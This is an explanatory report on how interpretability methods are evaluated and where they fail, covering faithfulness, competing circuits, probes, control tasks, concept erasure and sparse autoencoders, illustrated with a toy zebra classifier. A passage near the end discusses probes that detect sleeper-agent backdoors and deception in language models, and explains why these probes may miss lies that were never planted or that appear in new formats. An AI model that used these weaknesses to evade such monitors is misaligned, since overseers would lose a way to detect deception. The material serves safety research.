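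Human annotations also record why an answer is right, but an explanation should cover wrong answers too. If the small network gives a deckchair a high zebra score because of its stripes, a faithful explanation highlights the stripes. An annotator looking for evidence of a zebra would mark nothing, so the faithful explanation would score poorly against the annotation.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions. The system would be useful for detecting errors, but every explanation would be false. Explanations that models write about themselves may also be unfaithful, because training on human-written explanations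 rewards text that sounds right.

Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so there will always be an input where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of looking for a perfectly faithful method. Researchers would then establish for which models, tasks or regions of input space a method is faithful enough to be useful.

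### A framework with five dimensions

Barez and colleagues have since proposed measuring explanations of a network's internals along five dimensions. They want researchers to report all five, because published studies tend to report only the measures on which a method does well, often on hand-picked examples and without a simple baseline such as random directions. Several of their measures use the intervention effect

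*s*(*S*, *x*) = *M*(original run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with *S* replaced)

where *S* is a set of components and *M* measures performance on the behaviour, for instance the score of the correct answer.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Attribution faithfulness** | Whether the importance scores that a method assigns match the components' causal effects | Correlation between the method's scores and *s*(*S*, *x*) across inputs |
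| **Completeness** | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for | Share of inputs on which replacing *S* has a sizeable effect |
| **Stability** | Whether the findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement between runs with different random seeds, or between paraphrases of a prompt |
| **Causal validity** | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Share of performance lost after ablating *S* |
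| **Human interpretability** | Whether the explanation helps people understand and use the model | Gain in accuracy when people predict outputs with the explanation |

The first four rows together cover what this report calls faithfulness. They are separate because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a method may estimate each component's effect accurately but find only a third of the components involved. The human interpretability dimension is closer to usefulness than to plausibility, since none of its measures is based on whether people like an explanation.

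The measures of causal validity are simple ratios. The necessity of *S* is 1 minus the ratio of average performance after ablating *S* to average original performance. Its sufficiency is the average performance with only *S* left intact, divided by the average original performance. Higher sufficiency scores are better here, unlike in ERASER. Specificity is the effect of *S* on the target behaviour as a share of its total effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

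Applying them to the small network shows how much the results depend on the choice of inputs. The behaviour here is giving a high score to striped pictures, and neurons are ablated by setting them to zero. If all the striped pictures also show grass, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 throughout. Neuron *a* has a necessity and sufficiency of 1 and neuron *b* has 0 for both, which suggests that only *a* contributes to the score. On striped pictures without grass, each neuron is 1, and each has a necessity and sufficiency of one half. Neuron *b* also affects pictures of grass without stripes, where ablating it raises the score from 0 to 1. Testing control pictures, as the framework recommends, would reveal this.

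Barez and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposed framework. Other formulas could be just as reasonable, the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary, and measuring everything may take too much computation for a large model. Some ratios, such as those for how much of a behaviour patching restores, can also go far above 1 or below 0 when the denominator is small.

### Can a method that only reads quantities off be unfaithful?

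Søgaard argues that only global methods, which fit parameters to a sample, can be unfaithful. If he were right, most of this worry about attribution methods would be misplaced. He defines a method as faithful if the parameters it fits reach a loss of zero. A probe can fail this test because its predictions may differ from the labels it should reproduce. A gradient or an attention weight does not imitate anything and has no loss to minimise, so Søgaard concludes that it cannot be unfaithful, although he concedes in a footnote that people can misinterpret it.

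According to learning theory, explanation methods fitted to a sample are faithful only to the extent that their expected loss is low, and only on new data drawn from the same distribution as that sample.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition doesn't capture what people want from a faithful explanation, because a correct quantity can still support a false claim about the network. On striped pictures with grass, ablating neuron *b* has no effect, yet it is false that the network does not use neuron *b*. A gradient of zero can mislead in the same way, since a larger change may still alter the output. People publish gradients as evidence of what mattered, and that claim can be wrong even when the gradient is correct.

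Søgaard's definition also makes it too easy for fitted methods to count as faithful. A probe for grass on the small network reaches a loss of zero, so it counts as perfectly faithful whether or not the network uses grass. LIME is a local method in his scheme, so it cannot be unfaithful, even if its simple model fits the network's responses poorly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a better way to classify these failures. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans seemed to show regions responding to human emotions. The paper distinguishes estimation error, where results vary with the sample or the random seed, from misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. Søgaard's definition roughly covers these two. A third failure is a mismatch between the quantity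 measured and the claim drawn from it, such as reporting that a network computes a concept because a probe can decode it. Methods without fitted parameters avoid most estimation error but are as prone to this mismatch as any others.

The paper also recommends checking for such mismatches by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. In its example, a probe on the activations of an untrained version of the language model BERT still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The probe's accuracy was measured correctly, but it could not be evidence of anything the network had learned from training.

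### When several explanations pass the same tests

Non-identifiability, the remaining failure in that list, is the hardest to fix. An explanation is non-identifiable if other, incompatible explanations fit the evidence and meet the standards in use equally well. Measuring the same quantities more carefully will not resolve this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the problem to two sources. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to distinguish between explanations, as when stripes and grass always appear together. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose a network has two neurons that both detect stripes, and its output is positive if either is active. A circuit with only one of these neurons reproduces the behaviour perfectly and passes a sufficiency test, but it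 leaves out part of the mechanism.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An explanation must therefore state which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them. Two explanations count as incompatible if they differ in the gates or in the neurons that implement them.

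They searched in both of the ways that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or about 45,500 explanations in all. In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate combinations of gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the gates under interchange interventions. Both candidates fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements.

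The pattern held across different networks and target gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

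Many of the 85 circuits are probably very similar, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. The circuit-first standard is also weak, because it only requires a circuit to reproduce the output and doesn't test how the full network behaves without that circuit. But the algorithm-first search used interchange interventions, which are among the strictest tests available, and different algorithms still passed for the same network. The larger experiments also skipped the densest circuits, so their counts are too low.

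Méloux and colleagues discuss whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so is good enough, just as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This argument is reasonable for those purposes, but accepting it means giving up the claim to have found the mechanism. Someone who wants to know whether a model is reasoning deceptively, for instance, needs more than an explanation that happens to fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same French research unit, argues that believing in one true algorithm does not remove the problem, because the evidence must still distinguish that algorithm from other algorithms that fit.

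Preferring the simplest explanation, another response to the problem, does not always leave just one candidate. Méloux and colleagues found that several remained, and in the example of the two stripe neurons, the two one-neuron circuits are equally simple, so simplicity does not distinguish them. Richer interventions work better there. Ablating both neurons together, and then each alone, shows that either is enough, so "either of these two" is a faithful description, which neither circuit provides. Where no test separates the candidates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

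Another fair objection is that networks with a handful of neurons prove little about large models. Méloux and colleagues went slightly further with a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but they could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old but real language model, works out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to ablate components and how to score a circuit, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and 44 per cent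 mainly in the late ones.

Some of that disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. Among circuits of equal size, two analyses still disagreed about the layers 27 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for circuits chosen at random. The method therefore did better than chance, but it is less reliable than a reader of any one analysis would suppose. Changing the settings also changes the standard a circuit has to meet, so this is not quite the situation Méloux and colleagues studied, and the evidence comes from one preprint about one task. But readers of a published circuit face much the same problem, because another competent researcher with the same model and software could have reported a different one.

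## Supervised methods: testing for a concept chosen in advance

A supervised method starts from a concept that people have already labelled, so nobody has to guess afterwards what a direction represents. This removes one source of rival explanations. But activations can reflect a concept that has no effect on the output, as they do with grass in the small network, and much of the research on supervised methods concerns this problem.

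### Training a linear probe

The simplest supervised method is the linear probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) distinguishes the dataset for the network's original task from the probing dataset, whose inputs are labelled for the property under study. A probe for grass might need 1,000 photographs that people have labelled "grass" or "no grass". The researcher runs the trained network on each photograph and records the activation vector *h* of one layer. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

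Logistic regression, a common choice of probe, turns each vector into a probability that the photograph shows grass:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *k*)))

Here *w* holds one weight per neuron and *k* is a constant. Training picks the *w* and *k* that minimise this loss, summed over the training examples:

−[*z* log *p* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)]

The label *z* is 1 for grass and 0 for no grass. If the probe gives *p* = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when there is grass and 2.3 when there is none, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to stop the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

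Probing studies usually report accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained probes on the language model BERT. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right 93.5 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most frequent label would have scored 86.1. Their probe for the beginnings of phrases was more impressive, because it scored 85.1 per cent against a baseline of only 59.3. The held-out examples should also be different enough from the training examples. A probe for tense could succeed by remembering that "walked" is past, so Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made sure that no word that reveals the answer appeared in both sets.

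On the small network, a probe using the direction (*a* − *b*)/2 detects grass perfectly. With *w* = (4, −4) and *k* = −4, it gives a probability of grass of 0.98 for both pictures with grass and 0.02 for both without. But moving the activations along (1, −1) does not change the zebra score, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses grass.

Researchers also use a probe's weights to find the neurons that carry a concept. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* explains that which neurons they find depends on the penalty applied to the weights when the probe is trained. A penalty on the weights' absolute size pushes most of them to zero and picks out a few specialised neurons, while a penalty on their squares spreads the weight over groups of neurons that respond together. The number of "grass neurons" a network seems to have therefore depends partly on the choice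 of penalty.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, brings the network's output into the test. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the procedure. The researcher collects pictures that contain a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that do not, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The vector *v* perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. TCAV then measures how quickly the score of a class, such as "zebra", changes as the activations move along *v*:

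*S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*F*(*h*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *F*(*h*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*F*(*h*(*x*))·*v*

*F* is the part of the network after the chosen layer. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for picture *x*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

In the small network *F* is *a* + *b*, so its gradient is (1, 1) for every picture. The vector for stripes is (1, 1), which gives *S* = 2 and a TCAV score of 100 per cent. The vector for grass is (1, −1), which gives *S* = 0 and a TCAV score of zero. Both results are correct, but the second is fragile because the score depends only on the sign of *S*. If noise in the sample changed the grass vector to (1, −0.99), *S* would be 0.01 for every picture and the TCAV score for grass would jump to 100 per cent, the same as for stripes. A TCAV score should therefore be read together with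 the size of the derivatives.

The result also depends on how the vector is computed. A popular shortcut skips the classifier and takes the mean activation of examples with the concept minus the mean of those without it. Suppose stripes appear in 80 per cent of pictures with grass and 20 per cent of pictures without. The mean activations are (1.8, −0.2) with grass and (0.2, 0.2) without, so their difference is (1.6, −0.4). Moving along this vector raises the zebra score by 1.2, which makes grass seem to affect the score when it doesn't. The whole increase comes from stripes, which add 2 to the score whenever they appear and are 60 percentage points more common in pictures with grass. On the same pictures, a classifier with only a light penalty on its weights would give a vector close to (1, −1), but a heavy penalty would move it towards the difference of the means.

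### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues (2017), tests single units. It works on image classifiers whose units, called filters, produce a map of activations across the image, and it requires images in which people have outlined each concept. For each image *x*, the method marks the places where the filter's activation exceeds a threshold and scales this mask *M*(*x*) up to the size of the image. It then compares the mask with *L*(*x*), the region that people labelled with the concept. The measure of agreement, intersection over union, is

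IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

where both sums run over all the images for that concept. If the IoU is high enough, the filter counts as a detector of the concept. A filter that covers 100 pixels, 80 of them inside a labelled region of 120, has an IoU of 80/140, or 0.57.

One label may not be enough to describe a filter. Lee, Lanza and Wermter describe an extension by Mu and colleagues that searches for logical combinations of labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and reaches higher IoUs. The table below uses the small network to show what these combinations add and what they miss. It treats each of the four pictures as a single region and counts a neuron as active when its activation is above zero.

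| Label | IoU with neuron *a* | IoU with neuron *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Grass | 2/3 | 0 |
| Stripes or grass | 1 | 1/3 |
| Stripes without grass | 1/3 | 1 |

The single labels fit poorly, but the combinations fit perfectly. Neuron *a* detects "stripes or grass" and neuron *b* detects "stripes without grass". Adding 1 to the score for each neuron these labels mark as active predicts a zebra score of 1 for a picture of bare grass. The true score is 0, because neuron *b* is −1 for that picture and the threshold discards negative values. A perfect IoU shows that a label matches when a neuron is active, but it doesn't measure how strongly the neuron is active or how the next layer uses its output.

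Fong and Vedaldi questioned whether each concept belongs to a single filter, and found that weighted combinations of filters represented concepts better. Bau and colleagues later found some causal evidence for single units in networks that generate images. When they switched off the units that matched "tree", the generated scenes contained fewer trees.

### From "decodable" to "used"

A probe's accuracy is evidence only that a concept can be decoded from the network's activations. Researchers often infer from this that the network represents the concept, and from there that the network uses it.

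Saying that a network "represents" a property can mean almost nothing. A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the property than the input does. If containing that information were enough to represent the property, the raw text of a sentence would represent its grammar at least as well as any language model does. Elazar and colleagues credit this argument to Pimentel and colleagues, who propose looking instead at how easily a probe can extract the property.

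How easily a concept can be extracted depends on the probe. In the small network, no linear probe can separate the two pictures that fit the concept "exactly one of stripes and grass" from the two that do not. A probe with a hidden layer can, because the absolute value of neuron *b* is 1 only for the two that fit. But the probe has to compute this absolute value itself, which the network never does. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that will do, but warn that low accuracy does not prove a property is absent, since the probe may be too simple.

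They also recommend a measure by Voita and Titov that accounts for the probe's complexity. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises its labels needs a long description, so it can score poorly even when its accuracy is high.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and used that label wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined a probe's selectivity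 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one does nearly as well on random labels. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes them. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not.

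*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a control task does not fully isolate the probe's own contribution. The control labels depend on the word's identity, which the activations encode, so some of the accuracy on the control task may come from the activations. The probe proposed in the paper scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper pointed the other way.

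One of Hewitt and Liang's own results fits the objection. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

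Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a particular activation vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

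### Concepts a network encodes but does not need

Even a selective probe on a simple direction may find information the network does not use. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose an answer, and another on the same amount of ordinary data with mixed tenses. They then probed both networks for tense.

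For one type of network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.9 per cent when it had not, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Results were similar for the grammatical number of subjects and objects. Most of the information seems to have come from the networks' initial word vectors, which came from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. That was still above chance, and the networks for which tense was useless still encoded it about as well as the others.

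They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, although it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers encoded less of it, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have the capacity.

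These networks were small by current standards, and none was a transformer. The result still shows that a network can represent information without using it, but leaves open how often this happens in large models. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) found a related failure when studying subject-verb agreement in language models: the usual probing measures could not identify which words' activations held the information that mattered for agreement.

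### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tests directly whether a network uses a concept, by ablating the concept instead of a neuron or a block. If *w* is the direction that a probe found, the following projection removes it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

For a zebra on grass in the small network, *h* is (2, 0). Erasing the grass direction (1, −1) leaves (1, 1), and the zebra score is still 2. For all four pictures, erasure gives *a* = *b* = *s*, so *h* no longer depends on grass and the score is unchanged. Erasure therefore correctly shows that the network does not use grass.

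The result depends on erasing the right direction, however. Erasing the difference of the means, (1.6, −0.4), lowers the score of the zebra on grass from 2 to 0.59, because it also removes most of the stripes. It doesn't remove grass completely either, because the four pictures still have four different activation vectors, and a nonlinear probe could be used to identify which of them contain grass.

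Removing a concept from a large model usually takes more than one projection. Amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues, trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most frequent label. They applied it to BERT's final layer, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word, compared with about 94 per cent before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

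| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

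The clearest results are for parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Erasing information about phrase boundaries did not lower the score, although probes could detect them well. The probe results alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

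Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations, such as "subject" or "object", to predict words, but their control gives this little support. They removed 738 of 768 directions, which destroys almost all the information in BERT's representations, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the ones the probes had found. When BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, as it did in its original training, its accuracy was 4.67 per cent after either kind of removal. They also report no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, but with six properties, only a very strong correlation could have been significant.

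A concept can also matter much more for some kinds of words than for others, which an average doesn't show. With the words hidden, erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". It apparently used part-of-speech information mostly to identify where a function word belonged.

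### What erasure cannot settle

Erasure tests a correlation by experiment, but it has no reliable way to remove only one concept, because directions that predict a concept may also carry whatever tends to occur with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the erased labels back to the model as an extra input and retraining the last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, which suggests that the erasure had removed little else. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8 per cent, so the erasure had removed other information too.

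Erasure can also leave some of the concept behind. The algorithm removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may rebuild the concept from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a concept. Barez and colleagues add that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way.

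Replacing a concept can be more informative than removing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) contrasts its approach with amnesic methods on this basis, because it changes the information that the activations encode instead of only deleting it. Barez and colleagues describe a version that takes the activations from an input with the property and patches only the part along the probe's direction into a run on an input without the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the network uses what the probe found. The result applies only to the patched layer and position, and the concept might matter elsewhere.

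### Probes as detectors

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network uses the concept. An alarm, for example, only needs a direction that reliably separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The misleading difference of means works well as an alarm for grass. Multiplying it with the activations gives 2.0 and 3.2 for the pictures with grass, and 0 and 1.2 for those without, so any threshold between 1.2 and 2.0 classifies all four pictures correctly.

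MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used such a direction to detect "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a sign that the year is 2024. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the detector subtracts the model's mean activation on one set of short dialogues from its mean on another. The sets can be as simple as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and they need not contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Projecting the model's activations onto this difference separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

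MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the probe succeeded because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions could separate the two groups. If so, its success is weak evidence that this particular direction represents danger. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted, which might change the activations less.

Deception is a harder target because it is more specific than reacting to a trigger. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect it, and later papers have tested whether deception probes work on new data. The worry is that a probe may respond to something that merely accompanied deception in its training data. For example, if stripes and grass always appear together in a collection of pictures, a grass probe based on the difference of the means would be perfect on held-out pictures from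 that collection, but it would give a striped deckchair and a bare lawn the same value.

*Rift* (2026) tested whether a probe trained to detect lies about one subject also works on others. It used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to collect honest answers and lies about 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.000. The paper cautions that the probe may have learned the surface form of the template that produced the lies, rather than a general representation of lying. All three subjects used the same template, so testing across subjects cannot rule this out. A stricter test would train on one format of deception and test on another.

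Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran a similar test on text style. Probes that scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became very unreliable when the data shifted. When Kumar trained probes on a wider range of styles, they reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on new styles, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. An apparent tendency for probes to do worse on larger models also disappeared. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data rather than a basic limit of probes.

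That is good evidence about style, but style is easier to vary than the kind of deception. Researchers can rewrite an example in many styles, but they need to know what kinds of deception a model is capable of before they can collect examples of them. A probe trained on lies that researchers asked for may miss lies that the model tells without being asked to. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and early screening, but they consider it improper to judge a model's safety from probing results.

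### Concepts nobody thought to label

These methods test only the concepts that researchers list in advance. Suppose an image classifier raised its zebra score whenever a photograph carried a particular agency's watermark. Researchers could build excellent probes for stripes, grass and a hundred other concepts, and erase each concept properly, without discovering the watermark. They might notice that the concepts they had tested did not fully account for the score, but they could not use the probes to identify what was missing.

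Labels also take a lot of work to produce, and some kinds take more than others. Schwalbe explains that TCAV needs only a yes-or-no label for each picture, while methods that locate a concept within the picture need its outline. It is also hard to choose a set of concepts that is sufficient for the task, which is a well-known problem according to Lee and colleagues' review of computer vision.

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and colleagues, tests for many more concepts without requiring new labeled images. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space, to compare the images that most strongly activate a filter with the 20,000 most common English words, and it names the filter after the closest match. It would probably identify the concept "watermark". However, it cannot return a concept that has no common word, and it always assigns the closest match, even when the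 filter responds to nothing that English has a name for.

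## Unsupervised methods: decomposing activations without labels

An unsupervised method might find the watermark that nobody thought to label, because it searches the activations for recurring patterns and leaves the naming until afterwards. Nearly all such methods approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list:

*h* ≈ *Dz* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

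The matrix *D* is the dictionary, and its columns *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are directions called atoms. The dictionary is the same for every input, while the code *z* changes with the input and gives the amount of each atom.

### How the constraint determines the atoms

Many dictionaries satisfy this equation. In the small network's two-neuron layer, any two non-parallel directions can be combined to reproduce every activation vector exactly. The atoms a method returns therefore depend on the other constraints it places on *D* and *z*.

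| Method | Constraint | Result on the small network |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal component analysis** | Atoms are perpendicular and capture as much variance as possible | The axes of neurons *a* and *b*, if stripes and grass are correlated and have equal variance |
| **Clustering** | Exactly one atom is active, with a coefficient of 1 | One atom for each of the four kinds of picture |
| **Non-negative matrix factorisation** | No negative numbers in the dictionary or the code | Not applicable, because *b* can be −1 |
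| **Sparse coding** | Few atoms are active at once, but there may be more atoms than neurons | Stripes, grass and a third atom for the two together |

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean activations and picks the direction along which the data vary most. It then picks the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to it, and so on. For the small network,

Var(*a*) = Var(*s*) + Var(*g*) + 2 Cov(*s*, *g*)

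Var(*b*) = Var(*s*) + Var(*g*) − 2 Cov(*s*, *g*)

Cov(*a*, *b*) = Var(*s*) − Var(*g*)

If stripes and grass have equal variance, the two neurons are uncorrelated. If stripes and grass are also correlated, one neuron varies more than the other, and PCA returns the neurons' own axes. In the earlier collection, stripes appear in 80 per cent of pictures with grass and 20 per cent of those without. If half the pictures show grass, neuron *a* has a variance of 0.8 and neuron *b* has a variance of 0.2, so PCA returns the mixed neurons it was supposed to replace, with *a* as the main component. If the same network were given pictures in which stripes and grass were uncorrelated and had different variances, PCA would find both directions correctly.

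Clustering replaces each activation vector with the centre of its cluster. With four clusters, this rebuilds the small network's activations perfectly. But pictures with both stripes and grass get their own cluster, so no single atom represents stripes in every picture that has them.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows atoms to be added but never subtracted, so they tend to be parts of a whole. It requires non-negative activations, which ReLU layers produce but the small network doesn't.

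PCA and similar methods cannot return more atoms than the layer has dimensions. If networks store features in superposition, these methods must miss many of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a key reason researchers turned to sparse dictionaries, which can have many more atoms than dimensions.

Sparse coding keeps the number of active atoms small, usually by penalising the sum of the code's absolute values, ‖*z*‖₁. This penalty can lead to the wrong atoms, because merging concepts that occur together can reduce it. For example, stripes and grass might have the length-1 atoms (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A picture with both has the activations (2, 0), which require 1.41 of each atom, for a total penalty of 2.83. A merged atom, (1, 0), rebuilds the same activations with a single coefficient of 2, which reduces the penalty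 to 2. In the collection described above, adding the merged atom lowers the average penalty per picture from 1.41 to 1.08.

### Sparse autoencoders

Conventional sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every activation vector, which Barez and colleagues describe as impractical for modern language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains an encoder to compute the code in one step, together with a decoder that contains the dictionary:

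*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*′

Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily the second term penalises the code. The penalty uses the size of the code because the number of active units changes in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow. Researchers usually fix the length of each atom at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the atoms, without becoming any sparser.

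An SAE with three units can reproduce the merging problem exactly. Suppose the units compute ReLU(√2*b*), ReLU(−√2*b*) and ReLU(2*a* − 2), and their atoms are those for stripes, grass and both together. The reconstruction is perfect, and the penalty is lower than with only the stripes and grass atoms. But the "stripes" unit is off for a zebra on grass, because *b* is 0 in that picture.

The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If an atom should have a coefficient of 2, training minimises (2 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives *z* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the unit's activation is 1.8. Most of the newer variants avoid this:

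- **Gated SAEs** compute separately whether a unit is active and how strongly.
- **JumpReLU SAEs** learn a threshold for each unit and leave values above it unchanged.
- **TopK SAEs** keep the *k* largest values for each input and set the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK SAEs** keep the largest values across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more units than a simple one.

Barez and colleagues conclude that none of these is best for every purpose.

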